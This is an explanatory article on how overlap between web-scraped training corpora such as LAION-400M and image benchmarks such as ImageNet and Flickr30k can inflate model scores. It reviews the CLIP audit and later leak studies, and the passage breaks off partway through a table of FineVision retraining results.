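# Does web-scraped training data contaminate the evaluation of image-text models?

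## How a web page can end up in both the training data and the test

An image-text model is a machine-learning system that learns from pictures and text together. Some of these models sort photographs into categories or find the picture that fits a sentence, and others write answers to questions about a picture. Developers train them on image-text pairs, each made up of a picture and the text found with it on a web page, and the largest training sets hold billions of pairs. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. A benchmark score should show how well a model does on items it was not trained on. That is hard to guarantee when the training and test pictures both come from the public web, often from the same few sites.

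### From web page to training pair

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages into a public archive since 2008. It publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) put a recent snapshot at around 3 billion pages. Dataset builders use the code of each page, where a picture appears as an IMG tag that gives the address from which a browser should fetch the image file. Many of these tags also carry alt text, a description of the image for screen readers and for when the image fails to load. Builders extract the address and the alt text, download the image, and pair it with the alt text for training, without anyone having looked at the picture.

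The quality of alt text as a source of captions is uneven. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, which found that 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text, and 10.9% of those with alt text had something useless, such as the word "blank". Much of the rest is written for search engines. Dataset builders therefore filter the data heavily.

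LAION-400M, a corpus the German nonprofit LAION released in 2021, is a simple case. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (*LAION-400M*, 2021) dropped every image-text pair whose alt text had fewer than five characters or whose image file was smaller than 5 kilobytes. They removed duplicates by comparing addresses and alt texts. Then they ran each pair through CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image or a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, so that similar items lie close together. They discarded pairs whose two embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.3, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. They chose this cut-off by inspecting samples, and about 413 million pairs remained.

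The duplicate check compared addresses and words but not the images themselves, so one photograph stored at two addresses counts as two samples. The paper also describes no step for removing benchmark images.

CommonPool is some thirty times larger. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, built it as raw material for a competition in which participants design their own filters. They found about 88 billion distinct pairs of address and alt text in all the Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, tried to download about 40 billion, and got 16.8 billion. Removing sexual and otherwise unsafe content left 13.6 billion, and removing matches to the competition's test images left 13.1 billion. They drew the final 12.8 billion at random from those, and applied no CLIP cut-off at this stage. Their best filters later reduced the pool to DataComp-1B, which has 1.4 billion pairs.

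Both projects publish a table of image addresses and texts, not the images themselves, so anyone training a model has to download the images again. When Hong, Hutson and colleagues tried this in April 2025 for a random 12.8 million CommonPool entries, 21.4% of the links failed (*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025). A site owner can also put a different picture at an old address. Two laboratories that both report training on CommonPool have therefore probably trained on slightly different images, and someone who searches the corpus for test photographs years later is searching a slightly different set again.

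These two corpora get so much attention partly because researchers can inspect them. OpenAI never released the data behind CLIP, and few developers of commercial models say what they trained on. The public corpora are also widely used. The CommonPool files had over two million downloads by 2025, and LAION-5B, the successor to LAION-400M with 5.85 billion pairs, was used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

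### A few sites supply much of the material

A few websites supply hundreds of millions of the image-text pairs in LAION-5B, so two independent samples of the web's pictures may overlap more than the web's enormous number of sites would suggest. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp counted nearly 155 million pairs from the picture-sharing site Pinterest, about one in forty. Another 140 million came from Shopify, which hosts online shops, and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for slide presentations. These sites hold many images, and their alt text is produced in unusual ways. SlidePlayer seems to fill it in automatically with text from the slides, and Shopify merchants write it to climb the search rankings. *What's In My Big Data? (2023)* found that Shopify's image server accounts for more than 6% of the English part of LAION-5B. Since 6% of 2.3 billion is about 139 million,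 the two Shopify counts agree if nearly all of those pairs are in English.

A few domains also supply much of CommonPool. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that 50 domains supply about 45% of the English pairs in its two smaller versions. Of the pairs from those 50 domains, 27.1% are on content delivery networks, which are rented servers that store files for other people's websites, and 18.6% are on website-hosting services such as Wix and WordPress. Hong, Kohno and colleagues sorted CommonPool's sites by type and list shops, image servers and personal blogs among the most common.

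Such counts probably understate blogs and small sites, because the tables record the address of the image file, not of the page that displayed it. A picture on a blog may therefore be listed under Amazon's servers. Blogs are more visible in *OmniCorpus* (2024), a later collection of web documents that keeps pictures in place among the text. Blogspot and WordPress together supply over 10% of its images, and the photo hosts Flickr and Imgur also have large shares. Flickr matters most for contamination because benchmark builders have relied on it too.

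### What a model learns from the pairs

CLIP, which stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, set the pattern for learning from such data. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI assembled about 400 million pairs by searching for texts that matched one of roughly 500,000 queries, taking at most 20,000 pairs per query. The model has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each outputs an embedding. Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of N pairs the model computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, N² numbers in all, of which N belong to true pairs. Write s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and text j. The model then assigns text j to image i with probability

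exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch and τ is a number that controls how sharply the model prefers the best match. Training adjusts both encoders to make the probability of the true text as high as possible, and does the same in the other direction, from texts to images. What the model takes away from a pair is thus an association between that picture and that particular wording.

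The same model can also classify photographs, using a procedure described by Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues. A researcher writes a few prompts for each category, such as "a photo of a tabby cat", embeds them with the text encoder, and averages the embeddings to get one per category. The model then assigns each test photograph to the category whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not trained on the task's own labelled examples. CLIP reached 76.2% this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, where the previous best zero-shot result was 11.5%.

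A model tested "zero-shot" on ImageNet has not been trained on ImageNet's labelled examples, but it may have been trained on a picture that is also in ImageNet's test set, with alt text that names the animal in it. Its score would still count as zero-shot, even though the model could have learned from something very close to a test question and its answer.

Contamination is more complicated in vision-language models, which connect a language model to an image encoder (often CLIP or a relative of it) to answer questions about pictures. Developers usually train these models in stages, and Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Both Text and Images Leaked!* that test material can get in at each stage. The language model is first trained on a huge body of text, which may include the wording of benchmark questions. Next comes training on mixed images and text from the web, to align the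 encoder's output with what the language model can use. In the last stage, fine-tuning, the model is trained on questions and answers about images, which developers sometimes take from the training portions of the same benchmarks they later report results on. Some newer models are trained on images and text together from the start, so they could be exposed to a test item's image and text at the same time.

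Test images can also enter through the image encoder, which is trained on image-text pairs from the web before it is connected to a language model. The same images can then appear again in later training data. *ALLaVA (2024)*, a training set for vision-language models, reuses 469,000 LAION images from 122,000 domains. Searching only the fine-tuning data for test images covers the smallest part of the training data.

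### Where the tests get their pictures

Benchmark builders, like corpus builders, needed many varied photographs at low cost. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) lists the origins of several standard test sets. The table adds ObjectNet, which Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues mention as an exception.

| Benchmark | Source of the images | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
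| COCO | Flickr | Object annotations and five captions per image |
| Flickr30k | Flickr | Captions added for the dataset |
| Open Images | Flickr | Labels for classification and object detection |
| ImageNet (validation and test) | Flickr | Category labels |
| TextCaps | Open Images, and so Flickr | Captions written by people |
| Conceptual Captions | A crawl of English-language websites | Alt text, cleaned up |
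| ObjectNet | New photographs that paid workers took at home | Object labels |

Where a test's captions come from matters as much as where its images come from. COCO's captions were written for the dataset and don't appear on the original Flickr pages, so a scraper that collects a photograph from Flickr, or from a blog that reused it, normally collects different text with it. For Conceptual Captions, by contrast, the builders crawled web pages for images with alt text and then, as *Vision Language Transformers* (2023) recounts, filtered and cleaned that text into short captions. These are the reference answers against which a model's own captions are scored. A training corpus built from IMG tags will therefore tend to include both the image and the alt text from which its reference answer was made.

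ImageNet falls somewhere in between. Its builders added the labels, but each label only names the thing in the photograph, and the alt text often names it too. The CLIP similarity cut-off makes this more likely because it discards pairs whose text does not describe the picture.

### One photograph in two collections

In an invented example, a traveller posts a photograph of a blue fishing boat on a blog, with the alt text "Blue fishing boat on the beach at low tide". Some months later, a poster shop copies the photograph, crops it, shrinks the file and puts it on a product page with the alt text "Fishing boat beach print, coastal wall art".

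A team building a captioning benchmark crawls English-language sites and finds the blog. It keeps the photograph and shortens the alt text to "blue fishing boat on the beach", which becomes the reference caption. Meanwhile, Common Crawl archives the shop's page. A corpus builder extracts the IMG tag, downloads the trimmed picture from the shop's image server, checks that the text and image match well enough, and adds a row to the table.

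The photograph is now in both a benchmark and a training corpus, but very little in the records shows this. The two copies have different addresses, texts and image files, so a duplicate check like the one for LAION-400M would find nothing. The row in the corpus also can't be traced back to the shop's page, let alone to the blog, because, as Lee and colleagues stress, these tables leave out the address of the page.

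The same photograph can end up in both the training data and the test when two crawls independently collect it from the web, even if nobody copies anything from the benchmark. A recent publication date doesn't prevent this. If a benchmark's builders used existing web photographs, those may have been in training corpora for years before the benchmark came out. ObjectNet avoids this problem because people took new pictures for it.

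Test images can also enter the training data from the benchmark itself. Most test sets are public downloads, which is why Ramos and colleagues regard leakage as a pressing problem for scraped datasets. A pipeline that reads IMG tags will not unpack a compressed archive, but it will collect test images displayed on ordinary web pages, such as dataset browsers or tutorials. These copies are more likely to be exact, and a page that presents a dataset may well show the label beside the image. They can appear only after the benchmark exists, so an earlier scrape cannot contain them.

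Benchmark text can also enter training data without its image. Papers and blog posts reprint benchmark questions, sometimes with the answers, and a language model's text corpus can include them. An alt-text corpus like LAION-400M would mostly miss this material because it leaves out the body of the page. A corpus like *OmniCorpus* keeps text and images in their original order, so it could include a question, its image and its answer from one blog post.

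### When does overlap become contamination?

Researchers use inconsistent terms for this. Song and colleagues use "contamination" for any exposure of benchmark data during training, while Ramos and colleagues use "leakage" in much the same sense. It helps to distinguish overlap from its effects. Overlap means that an item, or part of it, occurs in both the training corpus and a benchmark, whether or not this affects the score. Contamination is overlap that can change a model's score, so that the score no longer measures performance on unseen items. Inflation is the number of percentage points by which contamination raises the score.

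Ramos and colleagues classify leaks by how closely a training image matches a test image. A hard leak is an identical copy, and a soft leak is a near-identical one. They compare CLIP embeddings and count a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more as hard, and anything from 0.95 up to 0.98 as soft. They also distinguish an image-only leak, where only the test image was in training, from a full leak, where the image appeared with its answer. Song and colleagues add a category for vision-language models, whose test items consist of a question, an image and an answer. In this category, the question may appear in the text corpus, with or without its answer, but the image does not.

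The poster shop's copy of the boat is a soft leak if the trimming was slight. It is also roughly image-only, although the shop's text contains "fishing boat" and "beach", which make up most of the reference caption, "blue fishing boat on the beach". If Common Crawl had also archived the blog page, the corpus would contain the original file with its original alt text, which would be a hard and almost full leak. Real cases will often fall between the categories like this, at least when the answer is a caption or the name of an object.

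If a fraction p of the test items overlap with the training corpus, and accuracy on those items is d percentage points higher than it would have been without the overlap, the overall score is inflated by p × d. With 3% overlap and a gain of 20 points on the affected items, the score rises by 0.6 points. The most that 3% overlap can add is 3 points, which would happen if the model went from failing every overlapping item to getting all of them right. This limit assumes that the overlap only helps on the copied items, which may not be true if the corpus also contains many pictures of the same kind as the test images (domain contamination). It also assumes that p is known, but p has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on how good the search for copies was.

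Schuhmann and colleagues, who built the LAION-5B training set, wrote in 2022 that it might overlap with the test sets they had used, and that any overlap could make accuracies look too high. They did not think this seriously threatened their results, and left measuring the overlap to future work.

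## The view that overlap is common but barely changes scores

Schuhmann and colleagues were relaxed about overlap in LAION-5B largely because OpenAI had already studied it for CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) searched the model's training data for copies of test images. They found matches for most of the tests they checked, but almost no effect on the scores. Researchers still use their method, and many cite their result instead of running their own check. On this view, web-scale training data normally contains copies of test images, and excluding those images from the test would change the score too little to matter.

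### How the CLIP audit worked

Radford and colleagues considered removing every test image from the corpus before training, but this only protects tests that the developers have chosen in advance. Anyone who later wanted to try the model on a new benchmark would have to pay for another training run or report a score with an unknown benefit from overlap. So the team left the copies in and measured how much they changed the scores.

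*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* checks 35 datasets for overlap with CLIP's training data. It uses a duplicate detector, a separate model trained to recognise an image after cropping, resizing and similar changes. A similarity threshold was chosen for each dataset by inspecting the closest matches by hand, aiming for very few false matches and, within that limit, as many true ones as possible. Test items with a training image above the threshold form the Overlap set, the rest form Clean, and All is the whole test. The paper computes the zero-shot accuracy of one large CLIP model on each set and reports accuracy on All minus accuracy on Clean. A positive difference is its estimate of how much overlap inflates the score.

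Overlap is usually a small set, so its accuracy can be high or low by luck. "Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" therefore uses a binomial test, which takes accuracy on Clean as the model's true accuracy and calculates the probability of getting at least as many Overlap items right by chance. It also reports 99.5% Clopper-Pearson intervals, which give the range of true accuracies consistent with the number of correct answers on Overlap. These intervals are valid for small samples because they are calculated directly from the binomial distribution.

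The detector found no overlap in 9 of the 35 datasets. Most of these contain synthetic or specialised images that people rarely post online, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, or pictures newer than the training data, such as ObjectNet. Radford and colleagues took this as a sign that the detector raises few false alarms. Across all 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%. Accuracy changed by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets. Two of those changes were statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which uses a stricter threshold to reduce chance findings across the 35 tests.

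The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a test of recognizing 500 kinds of bird, where 12.1% of the images overlapped. Country211, which tests whether a model can tell which country a photograph was taken in, had the most overlap, at 21.5%. Its images come from YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photographs, and CLIP's training data include a filtered part of it. Even so, its score rose by only 0.2 points, perhaps because the training captions often left out the location.

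### What a small total can hide

Inflation is the overlapping share p times the gain d on those items. Nobody can observe how the model would have done on them without the copies, so the audit uses accuracy on Clean instead. Write A, O and C for accuracy on All, Overlap and Clean. Since All is made up of the other two,

A = pO + (1 − p)C,

and subtracting C from both sides gives

A − C = p(O − C).

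Dividing a published total by p therefore gives the advantage on the overlapping items. This is 0.6 / 0.121, or about 5 points, for Birdsnap and 0.2 / 0.215, or about 0.9 points, for Country211. The advantage on overlapping items is more than five times as large for Birdsnap, although Birdsnap has a little over half as much overlap.

The 0.6-point difference on Birdsnap probably doesn't matter when comparing two models, unless their scores are very close. The 5-point advantage is the relevant figure for judging whether CLIP has memorized training images, but it is easy to miss in the total score.

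The 5-point advantage is uncertain. Birdsnap's test set has 2,149 images, of which about 260 overlap, so 5 points is about 13 extra right answers. For a model that gets roughly half of such images right, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 8 right answers. Most of the other datasets provide even less evidence. A test of 2,000 images with the median overlap has only 44 overlapping images, and a true advantage of 10 points on those would usually not be statistically significant. The lack of significant results in the audit is therefore weak evidence that CLIP learned nothing from the copies. It is much better evidence that overlap barely changes total scores, because a 10-point advantage on 2.2% of a test adds only 0.22 points to the score.

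### Missed copies and uneven subsets

One of two weaknesses Radford and colleagues acknowledged is that they did not know the detector's recall, the share of true copies it finds. They could check by eye that the matches it found were real, but they could not search 400 million images by hand for copies it had missed.

Missed copies do more than lower the estimate of p. They end up in Clean and raise its accuracy, which makes All minus Clean too small. Suppose the detector finds a share r of the true copies, and the missed copies help the model as much as the found ones. Then

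true inflation = (A − C) × (1 − p) / (r − p).

If the detector found only half of Birdsnap's copies, the real inflation would be about 1.4 points instead of 0.6. For a more typical test, with 3.2% measured overlap and a shift of 0.1 points, the real inflation would reach one point only if the detector missed nearly nine in ten copies. A miss rate that high seems unlikely after this much tuning, though nobody has ruled it out. Missed copies are also probably more heavily altered, so they may help a model less.

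False alarms, by contrast, leave the product p(O − C) about the same, provided that the wrongly flagged images are no easier or harder than the rest. Adding ordinary images to Overlap makes the advantage there look smaller, but it also makes Overlap larger.

That condition leads to the second weakness, which I'd expect to matter more in practice is how the two subsets differ in difficulty.

The Overlap and Clean subsets can differ in difficulty. On Kinetics-700, a test of recognising actions in video, accuracy was about 20 points lower on Overlap than on Clean. Many of the supposed copies were black frames between scenes, which match one another but show no action to recognise. In CIFAR-100, whose images have very low resolution, many matches were false alarms on small objects such as birds and planes. Radford and colleagues suspected that subtler differences exist in other datasets, and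 noted that they could hide a real benefit from training on the copies. Such differences can also make it look as if training on the copies helped when it didn't. If people mostly repost clear, attractive photographs, the copied images may be easy ones, and the model would score well on Overlap even without having trained on them.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calls the audit "not rigorous" because the audit assumes that overlapping images are like the rest of the test. The researchers removed test images identical or similar to those in YFCC100M and concluded that overlap had helped CLIP on tests of unusual images. But their filter removed similar images as well as copies, so the result can't be attributed to the copies.

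### Audits of other training sets

Evidence for this view also comes from a Google study published four years before CLIP. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) looked for overlap in JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million labelled web images. They found near-duplicates for 5,536 (11%) of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, on which researchers usually report scores. When they removed the near-duplicates from several tests and compared their models again, the trends did not change significantly.

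Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, trained models at Facebook to predict the hashtags of up to 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. They searched those photographs for copies of each test image. If at least one match was close enough, people inspected the 21 nearest. Overlap ranged from 0.12% on COCO to 0.41% on Places365, a test of recognising scenes. For three of the tests, they also reported worst-case accuracy, counting every duplicated test image as wrong. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.9% on ImageNet and from 58.0% to 57.6% on Places365.

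The worst-case method doesn't depend on whether copied images are easier or harder than others, so it avoids the Kinetics-700 problem. But it still depends on finding the copies, and it is informative only when there are few of them. On Birdsnap, it could lower CLIP's score by as much as 12.1 points.

Kolesnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, came closest to a direct test. They trained one image classifier on all of JFT-300M and another after removing the images that matched their tests, fewer than 50,000 in all. They evaluated both models on the same tests, so a difference in difficulty between two subsets could not distort the comparison, and saw no drastic difference in accuracy. They also tried removing the duplicates from the tests after training, which takes less compute and is the approach OpenAI later chose. Again, the scores barely changed.

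This is good evidence, but for a different kind of model. The classifiers learned from category labels instead of captions, and Kolesnikov and colleagues then fine-tuned them on each benchmark's own training images. On two of the five tests, accuracy was above 99%, so copies could hardly have raised it.

The nearest equivalent for image-text training is an experiment in *LiT*, by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021). They trained on image-text pairs under three levels of duplicate removal and found that zero-shot results "vary little". But their method trains only the text encoder, to match an image encoder that has already been trained. They had already removed test images from the image encoder's training data, so that encoder never learned from the copies. The result may not carry over to CLIP, which trains both encoders on the same pairs.

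The best-known figures for a public corpus come from *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), by the team behind OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The paper compared short image fingerprints from LAION-400M with those from ten test sets. Overlap was about 1% on ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k, but reached 3.80% on ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions of objects, and 5.15% on ImageNet-Sketch. Removing the matches changed accuracy from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R and from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch.

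Their search was deliberately simple, and its results don't always agree with those of the other audits. It matched only 0.02% of CIFAR-100, whereas Kolesnikov and colleagues found near-duplicates in JFT-300M for 4.9%. The two audits used different corpora and different detectors, and some of the gap is probably due to copies that the fingerprints missed. The search also produced false positives, mostly among sketches on plain backgrounds.

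The formula A − C = p(O − C) makes these audits comparable. The last column below gives the change in score divided by the overlapping share. These values are approximate because most of the published scores have only one decimal place.

| Test | Training data | Overlapping share | All − Clean, in points | Implied advantage on overlapping items, in points | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap | CLIP's corpus | 12.1% | +0.6 | +5 | Radford and colleagues |
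| Country211 | CLIP's corpus | 21.5% | +0.2 | +0.9 | Radford and colleagues |
| Oxford Pets | JFT-300M | 16.4% | +0.4 | +2.4 | Kolesnikov and colleagues |
| ImageNet | JFT-300M | 12.9% | −0.1 | −0.8 | Kolesnikov and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet | 7.7% | −0.8 | −10 | Kolesnikov and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ImageNet's own training images | 1.8% | −1.0 | −57 | Kolesnikov and colleagues |
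| ImageNet-R | LAION-400M | 3.8% | +0.11 | +2.9 | Cherti and colleagues |
| ImageNet-Sketch | LAION-400M | 5.15% | −0.02 | −0.4 | Cherti and colleagues |

The main strength of this view is that no total in the table is larger than one point. The implied advantages vary much more. The strangest case is the model trained on ImageNet's own training images, which got only about a quarter of the overlapping test images right, against 81% of the others. This may be because some photographs appear in ImageNet twice under different labels, so the model learned answers that count as wrong in the test. If so, the model did learn from the copies, and this lowered its score. A total near zero therefore doesn't show that a model learned nothing from the copies.

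*Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026) found much less overlap. It used three public collections of web images for training and searched them for 25,417 test images. The detector proposed 1,195 matching pairs, but manual inspection confirmed only 15 overlapping test images, or 0.06%. Removing those images barely changed how well three models matched images to captions.

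### Citing an audit instead of running one

Many researchers have since relied on these findings without repeating the search. Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, also trained on Instagram photographs. They skipped the duplicate check because Mahajan and colleagues had found so little overlap, though they acknowledged that the two teams may have sampled the photographs differently. Their inference is reasonable because both datasets came from the same site.

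It is harder to apply a result from one corpus to another. Schuhmann and colleagues used the CLIP audit to judge LAION-5B, which has over fourteen times as many pairs as CLIP's training set and was assembled by different people in a different way. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) then cited both OpenAI and the LAION-5B paper as reporting only isolated cases where overlap affects performance. The LAION-5B paper's finding rests on OpenAI's, so the two are not independent.

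Tu and colleagues add that they care about how models compare, not about absolute scores. Overlap wouldn't distort the comparison if it raised every model's score by the same amount, as it might for models trained on one corpus. But their 84 zero-shot models were trained on several corpora, including OpenAI's and LAION's, which may not contain the same test images.

A wrong number can also spread this way. Mahajan and colleagues state that 1.78% of ImageNet's validation images are in JFT-300M, citing the 2017 Google paper by Sun and colleagues. But in that paper, 1.78% (890 of 50,000 images) is the overlap with ImageNet's own training set. Its figure for JFT-300M is six times higher.

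Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette (2024), in *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification*, used the CLIP audit more carefully. They could not search OpenAI's private data, so they checked the audit's published results for each test and marked their own scores on tests where overlap had significantly helped CLIP or where they had no information. For example, they flagged CIFAR-100, where the audit had found about 5% overlap and a benefit to CLIP. They saw no clear pattern in their results. CLIP beat earlier methods on four datasets without known overlap and on three where overlap was possible.

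Developers with access to their own training data sometimes rely on assumptions too. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), who built DeepMind's vision-language model *Flamingo*, removed copies of six benchmarks from their image-text pairs, but not copies of three others that they used only after training. They argued that images from those three were unlikely to be on the web. This is plausible for VizWiz, whose photographs came through a mobile app, and for Hateful Memes, whose creators made the images themselves, but doubtful for TextVQA, whose images come from Flickr through Open Images. To test the assumption, they searched 185 million images from another part of their training data and found 1,314 possible duplicates, 125 of them exact. These matched the six benchmarks they had already dealt with, so the search did not settle whether TextVQA images were in the training data.

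## The view that leaked images make scores misleading

Developers carried out most of the audits that support the reassuring view, searching their own training data and judging for themselves whether their scores were sound. Ramos and colleagues want independent researchers to do this work too, because people use the same datasets and models for many tasks that the developers never checked. In their tests, a model trained on LAION-400M was much more accurate on test photographs with a near-identical match in that corpus. They regard this as a serious threat to fair evaluation, especially when researchers compare models trained on different data.

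### Test images in LAION-400M

Ramos and colleagues compared 20 splits (training, validation or test portions) of seven datasets. LAION-400M was by far the largest, and it contained images from every benchmark they checked it for. The share of test images with a hard or soft leak was 10.67% for Open Images, 9.60% for TextCaps, 4.64% for ImageNet, 4.59% for COCO and 1.81% for Flickr30k. The TextCaps figure is close to the Open Images one because TextCaps takes its images from Open Images.

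Soft leaks make up most of these totals. They reached nearly 8% on the worst-affected test, while hard leaks stayed at about 3% or below. Soft leaks probably explain much of the disagreement with Cherti and colleagues, whose simpler search of the same corpus matched only about 1% of ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k. According to Ramos and colleagues, the soft leaks that are not copies often show the same person or object in a different pose.

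Developers who avoid web scrapes and train only on curated datasets can still end up training on test images. About 1.5% of ImageNet's test photographs also appear in its training set. A similar share of COCO's validation and test images is in the training set of Open Images, probably because the builders of both datasets collected their pictures from Flickr.

### Accuracy on the leaked photographs

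To see whether the leaks affect scores, Ramos and colleagues ran a zero-shot test of a small LAION-trained OpenCLIP model on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They computed its accuracy separately for photographs with and without a match in LAION-400M. As a control, they drew random subsets of the same size as each leaked group.

| ImageNet photographs | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
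| All | 50,000 | 54.18% |
| Hard leaks | 271 | 60.15% |
| All except hard leaks | 49,729 | 54.15% |
| Random subset | 271 | 53.51% |
| Soft leaks | 2,281 | 67.65% |
| All except soft leaks | 47,719 | 53.54% |
| Random subset | 2,281 | 54.84% |

The published table lists 2,281 photographs both for the group with soft leaks and for the group without, but the accuracies average 54.18% only if the group without has 47,719. The soft leaks also seem to include the 271 identical images, since 2,281 is about 4.6% of the test set, close to the total leak rate for ImageNet.

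The model was 14.11 points more accurate on the soft leaks than on the remaining photographs, which is about 322 extra right answers. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 24, so luck can't explain the gap. The evidence from the hard leaks is much weaker, because a gap of six points on 271 photographs is about 16 extra right answers, or two standard deviations.

Leaving out all 2,281 leaked photographs lowers the model's score from 54.18% to 53.54%, a drop of 0.64 points. This matches the formula for All minus Clean, since 4.6% of 14.11 is about 0.64. The experiment therefore supports both views. Radford and colleagues would have reported the 0.64-point shift, which is in line with the largest they found for CLIP. Ramos and colleagues emphasise the 14.11-point advantage on the leaked photographs, nearly three times the 5 points that the CLIP audit implies for Birdsnap.

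As with Birdsnap, a difference of this size matters mainly in a close comparison, such as one between a model trained on LAION and one that wasn't. The effect may be larger on other datasets, such as Open Images, where 10.67% of the test images leaked. An advantage of 14 points on those images would add 1.5 points to the overall score, although Ramos and colleagues did not run that test.

The search was deliberately strict, so it may have missed some copies, and the real inflation could also be higher for that reason. If the search found only half of the leaked ImageNet photographs, and the others helped the model just as much, the real inflation would be about 1.3 points.

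### Are the leaked photographs just easier?

The CLIP audit's problem with uneven difficulty applies here too, and comparing the leaked photographs with random subsets doesn't solve it. A random subset has roughly the same mix of easy and hard photographs as the whole test, so its accuracy will be near 54% whatever the leaked photographs are like. The comparison shows that a group of 2,281 photographs doesn't reach 67.65% by luck, but it can't separate the effect of training on a photograph from the effect of the photograph being easy.

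If the model would have got 67.65% of the leaked photographs right anyway, the inflation is zero. If those photographs are harder than average, the inflation is more than 0.64 points. It can be at most 3.1 points, and only if the model would have got every one of them wrong without the leaks.

The ImageNet results suggest that difficulty plays a part. Excluding the 271 identical images, accuracy on the soft leaks was about 68.7%, more than eight points above accuracy on the hard leaks. If the model did well because it remembered particular photographs, identical copies should have helped at least as much as near-identical ones. A photograph with a near-identical match on the web may often show something common, such as a popular product or landmark, which a model trained on web images would probably recognise well without having seen that picture.

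Researchers could check this with fairly little compute by running a second model, trained on data without these photographs, on the same 2,281 images. If the second model was also 14 points more accurate on them than on the rest of ImageNet, the images are simply easier. If it showed no advantage, the leaks would be the likely cause of the first model's higher accuracy. Finding a suitable second model would be difficult because other web-scraped corpora may contain the same pictures. Ramos and colleagues report no such comparison, so their conclusion that the first model benefited from the leaks is plausible but unproven.

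Later work on aerial images found a similar pattern. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2026) splits a test set into exact duplicates of training images and images with no overlap. HiSup, a model that outlines objects in aerial photographs, scored much higher on the duplicates. People don't repost aerial survey images for their looks, so the easy-photograph explanation seems less likely here. But HiSup learned from images labeled with the correct outlines, so its results are a poor guide to how a model that learns from alt text would behave.

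### Finding the right caption

Ramos and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP on Flickr30k, where it had to find the right caption for a photograph among 31,783 captions. They drew 200 photographs at random from each group, ten times, and averaged how often the model's first choice was correct. It was correct 33.22% of the time on the full test and 45.55% on hard leaks. The rate was 34.90% on soft leaks and 33.05% on photographs without a soft leak, a difference well within the variation between draws.

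On Flickr30k, only identical images made a clear difference, whereas on ImageNet near-identical ones had the higher accuracy. The difference between the two tasks may explain this. A photograph of the same dog in another pose has the same ImageNet category, so training on it can help a model classify the test photograph. It helps less with choosing one caption out of thousands, where the right answer may depend on what the dog is doing. These results would fit a real effect of training on the leaked photographs, but they would also fit a mixture of memorization on Flickr30k and easy photographs on ImageNet.

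The small variation between draws makes the result look more precise than it is. Accuracy on the hard leaks varied by only 1.19 points between draws, compared with about 3 points for the other photographs. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the model is more consistent on pictures it has seen, but a simpler explanation is that there were few hard leaks to draw from. Soft leaks account for 1.09% of Flickr30k and all leaks for 1.81%, which leaves 0.72%, or about 229 photographs, as hard leaks. Any two draws of 200 from a pool of 229 consist mostly of the same photographs. With that much overlap, sampling theory predicts a variation of about 1.3 points, close to the 1.19 observed.

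Treating the hard leaks as a single sample of 229 photographs gives a standard error of about 3.3 points. Their 12-point advantage over the full test is more than three times that, so it is probably not due to chance. But because only 0.72% of the photographs are affected, it adds only about 0.09 points to the total score.

### Retraining without the matching images

Retraining on cleaned data, as Kolesnikov and colleagues did, avoids the problem that some photographs are easier than others. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) did this for vision-language models in *FineVision*. They used four training mixtures, each combining many existing datasets of images, questions and answers. The Cauldron, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian-7M were already public. The fourth, FineVision, was their own and combined more than 200 public datasets into 24 million training samples.

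They searched each mixture for images matching the test images of 66 benchmarks. Then they trained the same small model, with 460 million parameters, on each mixture with and without the matching images, and compared its average score on 11 benchmarks. The last column of this table shows the original average minus the drop.

| Training mixture | Training images that matched a benchmark | Average score | Drop after removal, in points | Average after removal |
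|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 3.05% | 38.9 | 2.8 | 36.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.15% | 35.9 | 2.7 | 33.2 |
| Cambrian-7M | 2.29% | 44.6 | 3.7 | 40.9 |
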